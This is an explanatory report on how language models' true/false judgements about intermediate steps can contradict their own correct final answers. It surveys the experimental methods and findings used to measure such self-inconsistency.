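# When a language model's yes/no judgements contradict its own correct answers

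## What counts as a contradiction between a judgement and an answer

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions by predicting text piece by piece. It sometimes solves a problem that takes several steps, then gives the wrong answer when a user asks whether one of those steps is true. For example, suppose a user asks how many pens are left if someone has three boxes of 7 pens and gives 5 pens away. The model correctly answers 16. The user then asks whether the statement "Three boxes of 7 pens hold 21 pens" is true or false, and the model answers "false".

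The pens problem is a composed task, meaning its answer depends on the results of two or more smaller steps. The model's final answer is 16, and its "false" is a step judgement, a yes/no or true/false answer about one step.

It looks like a flat contradiction, but 16 and the denial of 21 do not clash on their own. An owner who starts with 20 pens and gives away 4 also has 16 left. The clash needs one more statement, that what is left is the total minus 5. With T for the pens in the boxes at the start and L for the pens left, the model has committed itself to:

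- L = 16
- L = T − 5
- T ≠ 21

Adding 5 to 16 gives T = 21, which contradicts the last line. Any two of the three lines can be true together, so the model contradicts itself only if it also accepts the subtraction. A careful experimenter therefore asks the model about the subtraction too.

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) turns this kind of check into a procedure. Each answer is translated into a logical commitment, and a solver program tests whether all the commitments can be true together with the shared premises. If they cannot, the solver returns an "unsat core", a subset of the commitments that cannot all be true given the premises. The core depends on which premises are included. If "three boxes of 7" is a premise, T ≠ 21 is false by arithmetic alone, so the core contains only that denial and the model has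 simply made a mistake. If the only premise is the subtraction, the core contains both the answer 16 and the denial, so two of the model's own answers contradict each other.

An answer-judgement contradiction is a correct final answer together with a step judgement that cannot be true if that answer and the other accepted steps are true. Some definitions are broader. *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman, 2023), which studies models that answer questions about images, calls a model inconsistent whenever it accepts a sufficient condition and rejects a necessary one, whether or not its answers are correct. By that standard, a model that answers 15, accepts the subtraction and affirms 21 is also inconsistent. The narrower definition covers only the puzzling case, where the model gets the correct result but denies something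 the result implies.

Rejecting a step contradicts the final answer only if the answer and the other accepted steps together imply that step. It is not enough for the step to imply the answer. "The horse is white" implies "the horse is not brown", but a horse that is not brown may be black, so a model can answer "not brown" and reject "white" without contradicting itself.

### Three kinds of failure

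A model can reject a true step, as with the 21 pens. It can accept a false one, such as by answering "true" to "Three boxes of 7 pens hold 24 pens" after answering 16. It can also give the same answer to a statement and its negation, calling it true that the boxes hold 21 pens and also true that they do not. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

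*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) maps the answer for a statement to the answer required for its negation: "true" to "false", "false" to "true", and "unknown" to "unknown". A model that answers "unknown" to both the statement about the pens and its negation is therefore consistent.

A model that gives both statements the same true/false answer always gets one of them right. If it answers "true" to everything, it will get a perfect score when an experimenter asks only about true steps and a score of zero when they ask only about false ones. The experimenter needs to ask about both, and preferably their negations as well, to tell whether the model is making a judgement about pens or tends to give the same answer to any statement.

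### Where the contradiction sits among other errors

*SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar et al., 2020) sorts image models' answers into four groups, by whether the main question and a sub-question were each answered correctly. One main question is whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, and its sub-question is whether the bananas are mostly green or yellow. The same four groups work for the pens.

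| | Right step judgement | Wrong step judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Right final answer** | Answers 16, calls 21 true. Fits sound working but does not prove it. | Answers 16, calls 21 false. An answer-judgement contradiction, if 16 and the other accepted steps imply 21. |
| **Wrong final answer** | Answers 14, calls 21 true. The compositionality gap, if the model gets every step right. | Answers 15, calls 21 false. The wrong step may explain the wrong answer. |

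Tang, Ng and Tung, in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...* (2020), found cases that fit the top right cell, where systems answered a two-part question correctly but got one of its parts wrong.

The bottom left cell has been studied more. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, credit Press and colleagues (2022) with documenting the compositionality gap, in which a model answers every step of a question correctly but gets the whole question wrong. Their own tasks include going from a book to its author to the author's birth year. On examples where the model could solve every step, the smallest Llama 3 model still failed the whole task 72% of the time, and the largest 39%. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before answering, failed 18% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which does not. However, *AgentCoMa* (2025), a benchmark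 that combines a commonsense step with an arithmetic one, found an average gap of 29%, which was as large for reasoning models as for others.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, applied a stricter test to competition-style mathematics. They counted a problem if the model solved each intermediate step separately in at least one of eight attempts but never solved the whole problem, even when given all the steps and their answers. Depending on the model, 33% to 48% of 354 problems met this test, or 24% to 37% after the researchers removed likely grading errors. These shares apply to a hard set of problems, which the researchers had selected because one small model could solve the steps but not the whole problem.

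The two diagonal cells are not exact opposites, though, because the compositionality gap requires every step to be right, whereas a single wrong judgement is enough for a contradiction. Studies of the gap also usually ask the model for a step's result ("How many pens do three boxes of 7 hold?"), whereas a step judgement is the model's verdict on a result that someone else proposes. A model could answer 21 to the open question and still judge 21 to be false when someone else proposes it.

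One established measure of self-consistency covers only some of the cases in the top right cell. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) replaces a step with the model's own answer to it and checks whether the final answer changes. Suppose a model answers 20 for 3 × 7, and 16 for 3 × 7 − 5. Substituting its answer for the step gives 20 − 5. If the model answers 16 again, the paper counts it as inconsistent. If it answers 15, the paper counts it as neither consistent nor inconsistent, on the ground that a wrong answer to the step need not imply anything about the whole. The measure therefore leaves out a model that gets the step wrong and the whole right, but calculates correctly from its own wrong result.

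### How a model produces its answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each often a word or part of a word. To produce one token, it runs the text so far through all its layers once. This is called a forward pass, and it gives a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the next pass starts from the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens.

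A bare "false" thus comes out of a single forward pass. "16" may too, if the model answers at once. But a model can also write out its reasoning before the final answer, such as "3 × 7 = 21, 21 − 5 = 16". This is called a chain of thought, and each later pass can use the 21 as input. Comparing a final answer reached this way with a one-word judgement means comparing the result of many passes with the result of one. This mismatch is easy to create by accident. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No", before any explanation, over 95% of the time on their yes/no questions.

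The rest of the text matters too. If the user asks about the 21 pens in the same conversation, the model's input for the judgement also includes its earlier answer of 16 and any working. In a fresh context, meaning a new conversation without its earlier answer, the input is only the question.

Earlier text can make a judgement more accurate, since a model that has written "3 × 7 = 21" can copy it, but it may also make the model repeat a mistake. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as a factorisation, but in a separate session it answered that 13 is not a factor. Across three sets of questions, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified 87% of such false claims when they were presented separately, and ChatGPT 67%. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) calls this problem anchoring, in which a model's first output biases its later review towards confirming that output. In *Do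 LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues observed errors spreading from one reply to the next in real conversations. In one case, a setting from code for UMAP, a data-visualisation method, caused a bug in code for another method, t-SNE.

The size of the effect varies. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave models 48 arithmetic problems a piece at a time, with and without their own earlier replies in view. Keeping the replies cut final success from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. A third model's drop from 96% to 85% was not statistically significant. The version without the replies was still not a fresh context, because it kept the user's earlier messages. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compares a condition with no preceding conversation to one that keeps the original question and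 the model's correct first answer. Two models did slightly better with the earlier exchange and one did about 20 percentage points worse, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests.

A judgement made in the same conversation as the answer partly measures how a model treats its own words. Asking in a fresh context removes that influence, but the question then has to include the facts needed to answer it. A model can't judge whether "The boxes hold 21 pens" is true in a conversation where nobody has described the boxes.

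### Hard cases

Suppose the user had asked, "Do the boxes hold 21 pens?" They hold 16 after the owner gives 5 away, so "no" could be correct if the model takes the question to be about the boxes after the giveaway, even if the experimenter meant before it. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a useful standard for ruling out such cases. A hard contradiction requires two claims about the same object, under the same conditions and at the same time, that cannot both be true and neither of which the model has withdrawn. Hedged statements do not count. The standard is still difficult to apply to free text. When compared with human labels, the AI judges tested in the paper had F1 scores between 56% and 63% on contradictions and above 80% on repetition, where F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A yes/no question makes scoring easier, but only if it can be read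 in just one way.

The problem can also be solved without the number 21. A solver can suppose that the owner takes all 5 pens from one box, leaving 2, and then add the 14 in the other boxes. The judgement still contradicts the answer, because 16 and the subtraction together imply 21. But the experimenter no longer has grounds to say that the model used the step it denies. Whether the model's reasoning is faithful, meaning that the written working reflects the process that produced the answer, is a separate question.

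The banana example may not be a contradiction, because a model may call the banana ripe for its black spots, and "ripe" does not imply "yellow". Selvaraju and colleagues concede that it was too hard to verify that a sub-question was necessary, since annotators would have to think of every possible way to answer the main question. They instead tested whether the sub-questions were sufficient. People who saw only the sub-questions and their answers, with no image, got 89% of the main questions right, compared with 52% with no visual information. That is good evidence that the sub-answers lead to the main answer, but a contradiction requires the main answer to imply the sub-answer. The top right cell of their table therefore contains some cases that are not contradictions.

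Slips that the model corrects should not count. If it writes "3 × 7 = 24, no, 21" and goes on to 16, it has withdrawn the 24. Under the grading instructions in *OPV* (2025), a system for checking long solutions, a step is correct if a later revision repairs it, and only the last revision counts. The same rule should apply to judgements. A model may write "False. Wait, 3 × 7 is 21, so true", and a program that scores only the first word will record a contradiction even though the model has corrected its judgement.

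Chance can also make a model seem to contradict itself. Suppose a model answers 16 in 90% of runs and calls the step false in 10%. If the two vary independently, 9% of pairs will look like contradictions (0.9 × 0.1), although the model's usual answers agree. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) notes that the most probable answer typically dominates in practice, so it makes sense to repeat both questions and compare the usual answers. Greedy decoding removes the random draw but not every source of variation. In *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026), rerunning questions one at a time reproduced only 41 of 64 labels that models had given when the software processed questions in batches. Even with repetition, as Salla and colleagues point out, taking a majority vote on each question separately can leave a set of answers that cannot all be true. For example, if a model answers 16 in 90% of runs and denies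 the 21 in 80%, its usual answers contradict each other, and more sampling won't change that.

### The candidate explanations

Contradictions that survive these checks have three main explanations, and more than one may be true. First, the wording or format of the yes/no question may mislead the model, or the model may have an affirmation bias, a tendency to answer "yes" or "true" whatever the question, so that its judgement reveals little about the arithmetic. Second, the network may use partly separate machinery to compute a result and to check a proposed one, so the checking can fail where the computing works. Third, the model may have reached its answer without the intermediate step, through a shortcut, a remembered answer or direct computation, in which the network produces the final answer with no detectable internal representation of the intermediate result. In the pens problem, such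 a model would get from 3, 7 and 5 to 16 without detectably representing 21.

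## Asking the whole question and its parts separately

The simplest way to look for these contradictions is to ask a model a multi-step question, ask it each part separately, and compare the answers. Researchers have done this since at least 2020, first with specialised reading systems and later with large language models. Most used open sub-questions rather than true/false ones, so the model had to give the result of each step.

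A wrong answer to an open sub-question suggests that the model will also misjudge that step, but doesn't guarantee it. To be consistent, a model that answers that the three boxes of pens hold 24 must reject 21. It may still accept 21 when a user proposes it, because the user has supplied the number the model failed to find. The error rate on open sub-questions is an even poorer guide to the error rate on yes/no judgements, because a model that guesses will almost never produce 21 but has an even chance of getting a true/false question right. So these tests can show that a model gets the whole question right and a part wrong, but not how often its yes/no judgements would go wrong in the same way.

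### Early tests on reading systems

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, three systems that predate today's language models and answer questions by reading supplied text. The questions came from HotpotQA, a collection in which each question links facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The systems had to find those two paragraphs among eight irrelevant ones.

One question asks in which year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film with Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days* and the year is 1999. In the paper's example, a system answers 1999 both to the whole question and to a version that names *End of Days*. But it answers *True Lies* when asked which film has Schwarzenegger in that role.

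The researchers used software to split each question into two sub-questions, and people checked and corrected 1,000 of the results. Depending on the system, it got at least one sub-question wrong for 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions it had answered correctly.

Part of that rate comes from strict scoring. The researchers first required an exact match, which rejects "1986 to 2013" if the answer key has "from 1986 to 2013". They then tried a looser rule based on F1, which here measures the overlap in words between two answers. This rule accepts an answer with an F1 above 0.8, or above 0.6 if one answer contains the other. With it, their results still give a failure rate of about 38% to 49%, which is more than 10 percentage points lower than with exact matching. For DecompRC, the number of questions with a correct overall answer rises from 631 to 770, and the number of those with a wrong part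 falls from 318 to 296.

The exact-match results also show that DecompRC was hardly more likely to get the whole question wrong when it got the first part wrong. The table gives the share of questions on which it got each part wrong.

| | Whole question right (631) | Whole question wrong (369) |
|---|---|---|
| **First part wrong** | 39% | 41% |
| **Second part wrong** | 20% | 83% |

If DecompRC usually identified the film before looking for the year, it should have missed the film much more often when it got the whole question wrong. The second part does show a large difference, as expected, since it has the same answer as the whole question. The researchers suggest that the systems matched words in the question to nearby words in the text. "Guns N' Roses" appears close to "1999", so a system can find the year without knowing which film Schwarzenegger was in.

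The 39% and 41% fit that explanation but don't prove it. The whole question contains more clues than its first part, so DecompRC may have used the band's name to identify the film and then failed when asked the first part without it. These systems were also built for two-part questions, so a short question may have been unfamiliar. Under the looser scoring rule, DecompRC missed the first part on 27% of the questions it got right and 34% of those it got wrong, so some connection between the two answers reappears.

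Some of these cases also may not be contradictions. The answer 1999 doesn't imply that the film is *End of Days*, since the band could have promoted another film that year. The published rates count cases where the model answers the whole question correctly but gets parts wrong, and an unknown share of those are contradictions.

### Putting the model's own answer back into the question

Chen and colleagues tested for conflict more directly, with the substitution test described earlier. Let p be the part, such as 3 × 7, and let W(p) be the whole, such as 3 × 7 − 5. Let g stand for the answer the model gives under greedy decoding. W(g(p)) is then the whole question with the model's answer in place of the part. Their definition has three cases, in which "=" means "has the same meaning as":

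- **Consistent:** g(p) is correct, and g(W(p)) = g(W(g(p))).
- **Inconsistent, with the part wrong:** g(p) is incorrect, but g(W(p)) = g(W(g(p))).
- **Inconsistent, with the part right:** g(p) is correct, but g(W(p)) ≠ g(W(g(p))).

The second case includes the earlier example of a model that gets 3 × 7 wrong but still correctly answers 16 for 3 × 7 − 5. It also includes a model that answers 20 for 3 × 7, and 15 for both 3 × 7 − 5 and 20 − 5. That model has made an arithmetic mistake, but its three answers are consistent with each other. The definition can't distinguish the two models because it doesn't depend on whether the answer to the whole question is correct.

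Chen and colleagues ran the test on several GPT-3 models and GPT-4 between August 2022 and June 2023. They generated 400 arithmetic expressions with nested brackets, using numbers from 1 to 999, and asked the models for the value of each whole expression and of every bracketed part. Each prompt included three to ten worked examples. The two best models, GPT-4 and the largest GPT-3 model, were consistent less than 50% of the time.

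A second task was to translate questions about US geography into database queries. A model passed if, for example, its query for "city with the most population" was correct and also appeared inside its query for the state that has that city. The same two models passed less than 65% of the time. This test was more lenient than the arithmetic one because the model didn't have to get the full query right.

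In about 90% of the arithmetic failures, the model got the part right but gave different answers to the two versions of the whole. The other 10% or so began with a wrong part, as in the pens example, and some of those may have been consistent mistakes of the 20-and-15 kind. In the geography task, about 41% of failures began with a wrong part. On arithmetic, nearly all the models were correct slightly more often than they were consistent. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that a model may get a final answer right and an intermediate step wrong, or the reverse. These models are now old, and GPT-4 was already much more consistent at arithmetic than its predecessors, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

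### Comparing two routes to the same answer

*Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) introduces a newer measure that doesn't need an answer key. A model answers a question directly, then answers its parts in order, with each answer inserted into the next question. The model is consistent if both routes end at the same answer. The name comes from operads, mathematical structures that describe how operations with several inputs and one output combine.

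*Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs* (Bottman and Richardson, 2026) gives a stricter definition of consistency for longer chains of questions. For example, a chain might consist of three questions: when the Second World War ended, who was president at that time, and who that president's wife was. An experimenter can merge the first question with the second, the second with the third, both pairs or neither, which gives four versions. A chain of n questions has 2ⁿ⁻¹ versions, and a consistent model must give the same final answer to all of them.

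Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, gave inconsistent answers. When the researchers merged everything into one question, asking who was First Lady when the war ended, it answered "Eleanor Roosevelt". In the other three versions, it correctly answered "Bess Truman". This is the reverse of the pens example, since the model did better with the parts than with the whole. Operadic consistency treats both failures alike, because it checks only whether the answers agree.

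Bottman and colleagues applied the two-question version to twelve models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They used four collections of 403 to 625 questions, with a pair of sub-questions supplied by human annotators for each question. On every collection, the models that gave consistent answers more often were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. The researchers could predict a model's accuracy from its consistency alone, to within 3 percentage points on average.

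A strong correlation is partly to be expected, because a model that gets 90% of questions right by each route must agree with itself on at least 80% of them, if each question has only one right answer. The results for individual questions are more informative. Agreement between the routes helped predict which answers were correct even after the researchers accounted for how much a model's answers varied when they asked it the same question ten times. They found similar results for five models that reason before answering, using sub-questions extracted from the models' own chains of thought.

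One of the four collections, StrategyQA, has yes/no final answers, but they are verdicts on the whole problem rather than on a step, which is what this report needs. Bottman and colleagues also showed nine of the models their own final answers and asked whether each was correct, yes or no. A model's average probability of "yes" did not correlate significantly with its accuracy on any of the four collections.

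The two routes can also disagree when both answers are correct. One question asks which mythology the birthplace of Eutychides, an ancient Greek sculptor, belongs to. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "Greek mythology". Asked separately for the birthplace, it correctly answered "Sicyon". But the second sub-question left out mythology and asked only what Sicyon is a part of, so the model answered "Corinthia", the region of Greece where Sicyon lies. The check scored agreement between "Greek mythology" and "Corinthia" as zero, although they were true answers to different questions.

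### How often correct answers conflict with their parts

In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by checking every set of sub-questions by hand. They compared direct answers with step-by-step answers from nine models on 1,433 questions. The strongest were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. All nine answered from memory, without documents or a search engine.

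In one version of the test, the model saw all the sub-questions at once and answered them in a single reply. In another, it answered each sub-question in a separate call, without seeing the original question or the earlier exchanges, except for any earlier answers the researchers had inserted into the sub-question. A final call then combined the results. The second version is closer to asking about a step in a fresh context.

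Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether two answers had the same meaning. With separate calls, GPT-5.1's two routes agreed on 92% of questions from Mintaka, its easiest collection, but on only 60% of those from MuSiQue, its hardest.

Those rates include questions that the model got wrong by both routes. The more relevant figure is how often a correct direct answer conflicted with the step-by-step one. Madhwal and colleagues report a ratio from which it can be worked out. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 had 3.2 correct direct answers that agreed with the other route for every one that did not, so 1/(1 + 3.2), or about 24%, conflicted. The same calculation gives these shares for separate calls:

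| Model | Mintaka | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 3% | 14% | 24% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 4% | 16% | 26% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 9% | 29% | 40% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 21% | 34% | 59% |

Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring how often newer models answer a whole question correctly but get a part of it wrong. If the sub-questions are sound and the direct answer is correct, a conflicting step-by-step answer must contain a mistake. The true share of correct answers with a wrong part could be higher, because a model can get a step wrong and still reach the right answer, as with *True Lies* and 1999. It could be lower, because the judging model can make mistakes and some sub-questions may still be ambiguous. The 59% for Llama 3.1 8B is especially uncertain because the model answered only about 26 MuSiQue questions correctly.

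Splitting the question helped weak models and sometimes hurt strong ones. On MuSiQue, asking the parts in separate calls raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 9% to 16% but lowered that of GPT-5.1 from 54% to 46%. So on these questions, GPT-5.1 more often succeeded with the whole question and failed with the parts than the reverse.

When asked for the tallest building in the state where Yosemite National Park is located, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "Wilshire Grand Center", which matches the answer key. When asked the parts separately, it placed Yosemite in California but named Salesforce Tower as California's tallest building. Madhwal and colleagues attribute the Salesforce Tower answer to outdated information. The model may instead have used a different measure of height, since the Wilshire Grand Center is the taller of the two only if its spire counts. Either way, it gave different answers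 to two questions that differed only in whether they named the state. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that some correct direct answers come from shortcuts that bypass the intermediate facts, but only evidence from inside the network can settle whether they do.

Random variation seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 each MuSiQue question directly seven times and flagged the question if no answer appeared at least four times. This caught 5% of the model's wrong answers, whereas flagging disagreement between the direct answer and the separate calls caught 60%. GPT-5.1 usually repeated the same answer to the direct question, even when answering the parts separately led to a different one.

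A disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong. When GPT-5.1's two routes disagreed on MuSiQue, the direct answer was right 32% of the time. In the paper's breakdown for the single-reply version, only 18% of GPT-5.1's disagreements paired a correct direct answer with a wrong step-by-step one, and 67% paired two wrong answers. That breakdown is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. On a collection called CRAG, GPT-5.1's agreement rate leaves about 30 disagreements, and the ratio of agreeing to conflicting answers implies that about 8 of them, or 26%, had a correct direct answer, while the breakdown gives 11%.

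Madhwal and colleagues also compared these disagreements with a yes/no check, in which they showed a model its direct answer and asked whether it was sure. In their detailed comparison of three models on six collections, disagreement with the single-reply version detected wrong answers better, as measured by F1, in 17 of the 18 combinations. The yes/no check mostly failed because models said they were sure of wrong answers. On one collection, it caught 37% of Llama 3.3 70B's errors, compared with 90% for disagreement. The exception was GPT-5.1 on CRAG, where the model often gave the same wrong answer both ways. Combining the two checks worked best there, so the model's yes/no verdicts contained some information that its other answers did not.

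### The same fact in a short and a long request

A model's answer can change even when no step depends on another. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) wrote five factual questions about each of 600 topics. They asked 16 small models (1 billion to 12 billion parameters) each question alone, then asked for all five facts in one longer request.

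For nearly every model, the two answers were both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of the facts. More often than not both were wrong, and two different wrong answers still counted as matching. Where only one was right, it was usually the short answer. This is again the reverse of a correct whole with a wrong part, but the cause is different, since the five facts are independent and the longer request asks for more. Accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth.

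Grading errors may account for a good part of the mismatch. An AI judge graded the answers and agreed with a human on 92% of the short ones and about 95% of the long ones. If its errors on short and long answers were independent, it would grade about 12% of the pairs that really match as mismatched. The observed mismatch rate was 22% to 27%.

The researchers also switched off components in four of the smaller models, one at a time, to see which ones the model needed to produce each answer. The two sets of components overlapped slightly more when a model got a fact right in both formats (an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when it got only one right (0.27). Using this and similar measures, the researchers could predict whether the two answers would match in about three quarters of 240 cases, where guessing would get half. This supports the idea that the wording around a question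 affects how a model retrieves a fact. But both formats ask the model to produce an answer, so the result doesn't show whether checking a proposed answer uses different components.

### Judgements about order

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) collected answers that are much closer to step judgements. They gave twelve models pairs of items and asked which came first in time, or which lay further north or east. Each answer is a choice between two options, and the answers can conflict. For example, no timeline fits if a model puts A before B, B before C, and C before A.

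To score a model, the researchers looked for an ordering of all the items that agreed with as many of its answers as possible, then counted the answers that contradicted that ordering. They divided this count by the number of different pairs, which is N(N − 1)/2 for N items. Finding the best ordering is computationally hard, so they used an approximate method, and the true level of inconsistency may be lower than the score. On a set of 20 dates from the arts, which has 190 pairs, 8 of GPT-4o's answers contradicted the ordering, for a score of 4.2%.

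On the three sets of dates, where lower scores are better, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1% and 10%, GPT-4o between 1% and 14%, and o4-mini between 4% and 15%. Reasoning did not reliably help, since GPT-4o's scores fell between those of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. Smaller models did much worse. Qwen2-7B scored between 23% and 56% on dates, and DeepSeek-V2-16B reached 90% when comparing the east-west positions of US states.

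The highest scores can come from a fixed habit of answering rather than confusion about geography. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always says the first item comes before the second will contradict itself once on every pair and score 100%, whatever it knows.

Lin and colleagues also ran versions in which the prompt contained enough information to settle every answer. In these, the score is the error rate. GPT-4o made no errors on a fictional map when it had the coordinates of every place, but it got about 72% of comparisons wrong when the prompt gave only each place's position relative to the previous one, so that the model had to add up a chain of steps before judging. On the same chains, o4-mini made almost no errors. In a family-tree version, DeepSeek-R1 concluded that the same person was one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

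These experiments show that models can give two-way judgements that conflict with each other, even about simple facts. But they don't include a final answer that those judgements could contradict. To test for that kind of contradiction, an experimenter could ask a model to put all 20 events in order, then check whether any of its two-way judgements contradict that order.

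## Comparing what a model produces with what it accepts as true

Another way to look for these contradictions is to ask a model a question, then ask it whether its answer is correct. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from September 2023. ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

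This is close to an answer-judgement contradiction, because the model denies a result that it can produce. But the model judges the answer to the whole problem, 7 + 8, rather than a step in a longer one, so the test can't show whether a model would deny a step that its own answer depends on.

### Why a model that always says yes can pass

Li and colleagues call the model a generator when it produces an answer and a validator when it judges one. In their simplest definition, a model is consistent on a question if it judges its own answer to be correct. A model that always says "yes" is therefore perfectly consistent, even if its answers are wrong.

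To fix this, the experimenter asks the model at random for either a correct answer or a deliberately incorrect one, such as 98,815 for 89,541 − 9,374. The model then judges whether the answer is true. It is consistent only if it says "true" when it was asked for a correct answer and "false" when it was asked for an incorrect one. Because about half the requests are for incorrect answers, always saying "true" scores about 50%, the same as guessing.

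For other tasks, the model chooses between options A and B, which appear in random order, so always choosing A again scores about 50%. On trivia questions, one option is the answer the model gave as correct and the other is one it gave as misleading.

In June 2023, GPT-3.5 was consistent 79% of the time, GPT-4 76%, and the open model Alpaca-30B 60%. GPT-4 was consistent 95% of the time on trivia but only 76% on addition and subtraction. These models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

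A model with good judgement can also get a low score, because giving a wrong answer and then correctly rejecting it counts as an inconsistency. In one task, the model had to change one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 to make the result 52 (the 4 can become a 1). Alpaca-30B got only 44% of these problems right, but its judgements were 97% accurate, so most of its inconsistencies there were probably wrong answers that it was right to reject. On ordinary arithmetic, its judgements were only 74% accurate, so more of the inconsistencies must have come from bad judgement.

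*RankAlign* (2025) points out that the test is also limited to answers the model produced, and does not cover answers a user might propose.

### Models often recognise a fact before they can produce it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how the two abilities develop during training. Nobody knows how often a real fact appears in a model's training data, so they invented 150 facts, such as that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight models on them. The models had between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, with two sizes from each of four open families: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2.

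After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the models to name the cure, to judge the right cure and to judge a wrong one. The training data contained none of these questions. The models reasoned before answering. For each judgement, the researchers asked both whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

To compare the two abilities, Davidson and colleagues write a fact as a subject x, a relation r and a correct answer y\*, with ỹ as a plausible wrong answer. P is the probability that the model gives a particular reply. Averaged over all the facts, the two scores are:

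- **Generation:** U_G = P(y\* | x, r)
- **Verification:** U_V = (1 − α) × P(yes | x, r, y\*) + α × P(no | x, r, ỹ)

Here α is the probability that a user proposes a wrong answer. If users are wrong 10% of the time, a model that always says "yes" gets a verification score, U_V, of 0.9. The researchers therefore also define a corrected score, U_V − max(α, 1 − α), which is zero for that model. In their experiments, they set α to 0.5, which makes U_V the balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on true statements and accuracy on false ones.

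All eight models learned to verify facts before they learned to generate them. At one stage, models could judge the facts well above chance but could hardly produce any of them. Further training usually closed this gap, but never in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss, the error measure that training reduces, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts, but their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

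So the 7 + 8 example does not reflect a general weakness in judging. With facts, the reverse failure is more common, where a model recognises the name of a cure but can't supply it. One likely reason is that a judgement has only two possible replies, whereas naming the cure means choosing the right words from the whole vocabulary.

Arithmetic may be different. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap from a computational one, in which checking a solution takes less work than finding it. They also cite West and colleagues (2024), who found other kinds of task on which models were better at producing outputs than at judging them. The study did not cover facts that take several steps to work out.

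### Accepting both the old fact and the new one

Davidson and colleagues found the result closest to the contradiction this report covers when they changed a fact that models had already learned. They replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence and continued training. The models then produced the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to judge the two answers, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

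The training sentences never said that the old answer had become wrong, so nothing taught the models to reject it. News usually leaves this out too. For example, an article about a new prime minister rarely adds that the previous one no longer holds the job. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) say that a model trained to accept a new fact should also start rejecting the statements that fact rules out.

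In the pens example, this would be like a model answering 16 and then accepting that the boxes hold 24 pens. Training can therefore change what a model produces without changing what it accepts, so the two can differ even when the model is not confused by the question.

Accepting both answers is a contradiction only if the question has just one correct answer. A disease may have two cures, so a model that accepts two drugs for Blue Striped Axzazari could be right about both. The experiment also involved no intermediate steps. A follow-up could ask a longer question that depends on the new fact, then check whether a model that answers it correctly still accepts the old fact.

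### Basketball scores and song charts

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same patterns in commercial models using real facts from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 (with low reasoning effort) produced the correct final score 50% of the time. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the two judgements are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. It accepts both scores about 10% of the time and neither about 18%. So asking the model to judge both scores is more useful than asking it what the score was.

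GPT 5.4 still rejected the correct score in 20% of cases. A rejection contradicts the model's own answer only if the model could also produce that score. These averages are consistent with contradictions in anywhere from 0% to 20% of games. The rate would be 0% if the model rejected only scores it couldn't recall, and about 10% (0.5 × 0.2) if rejection were unrelated to recall.

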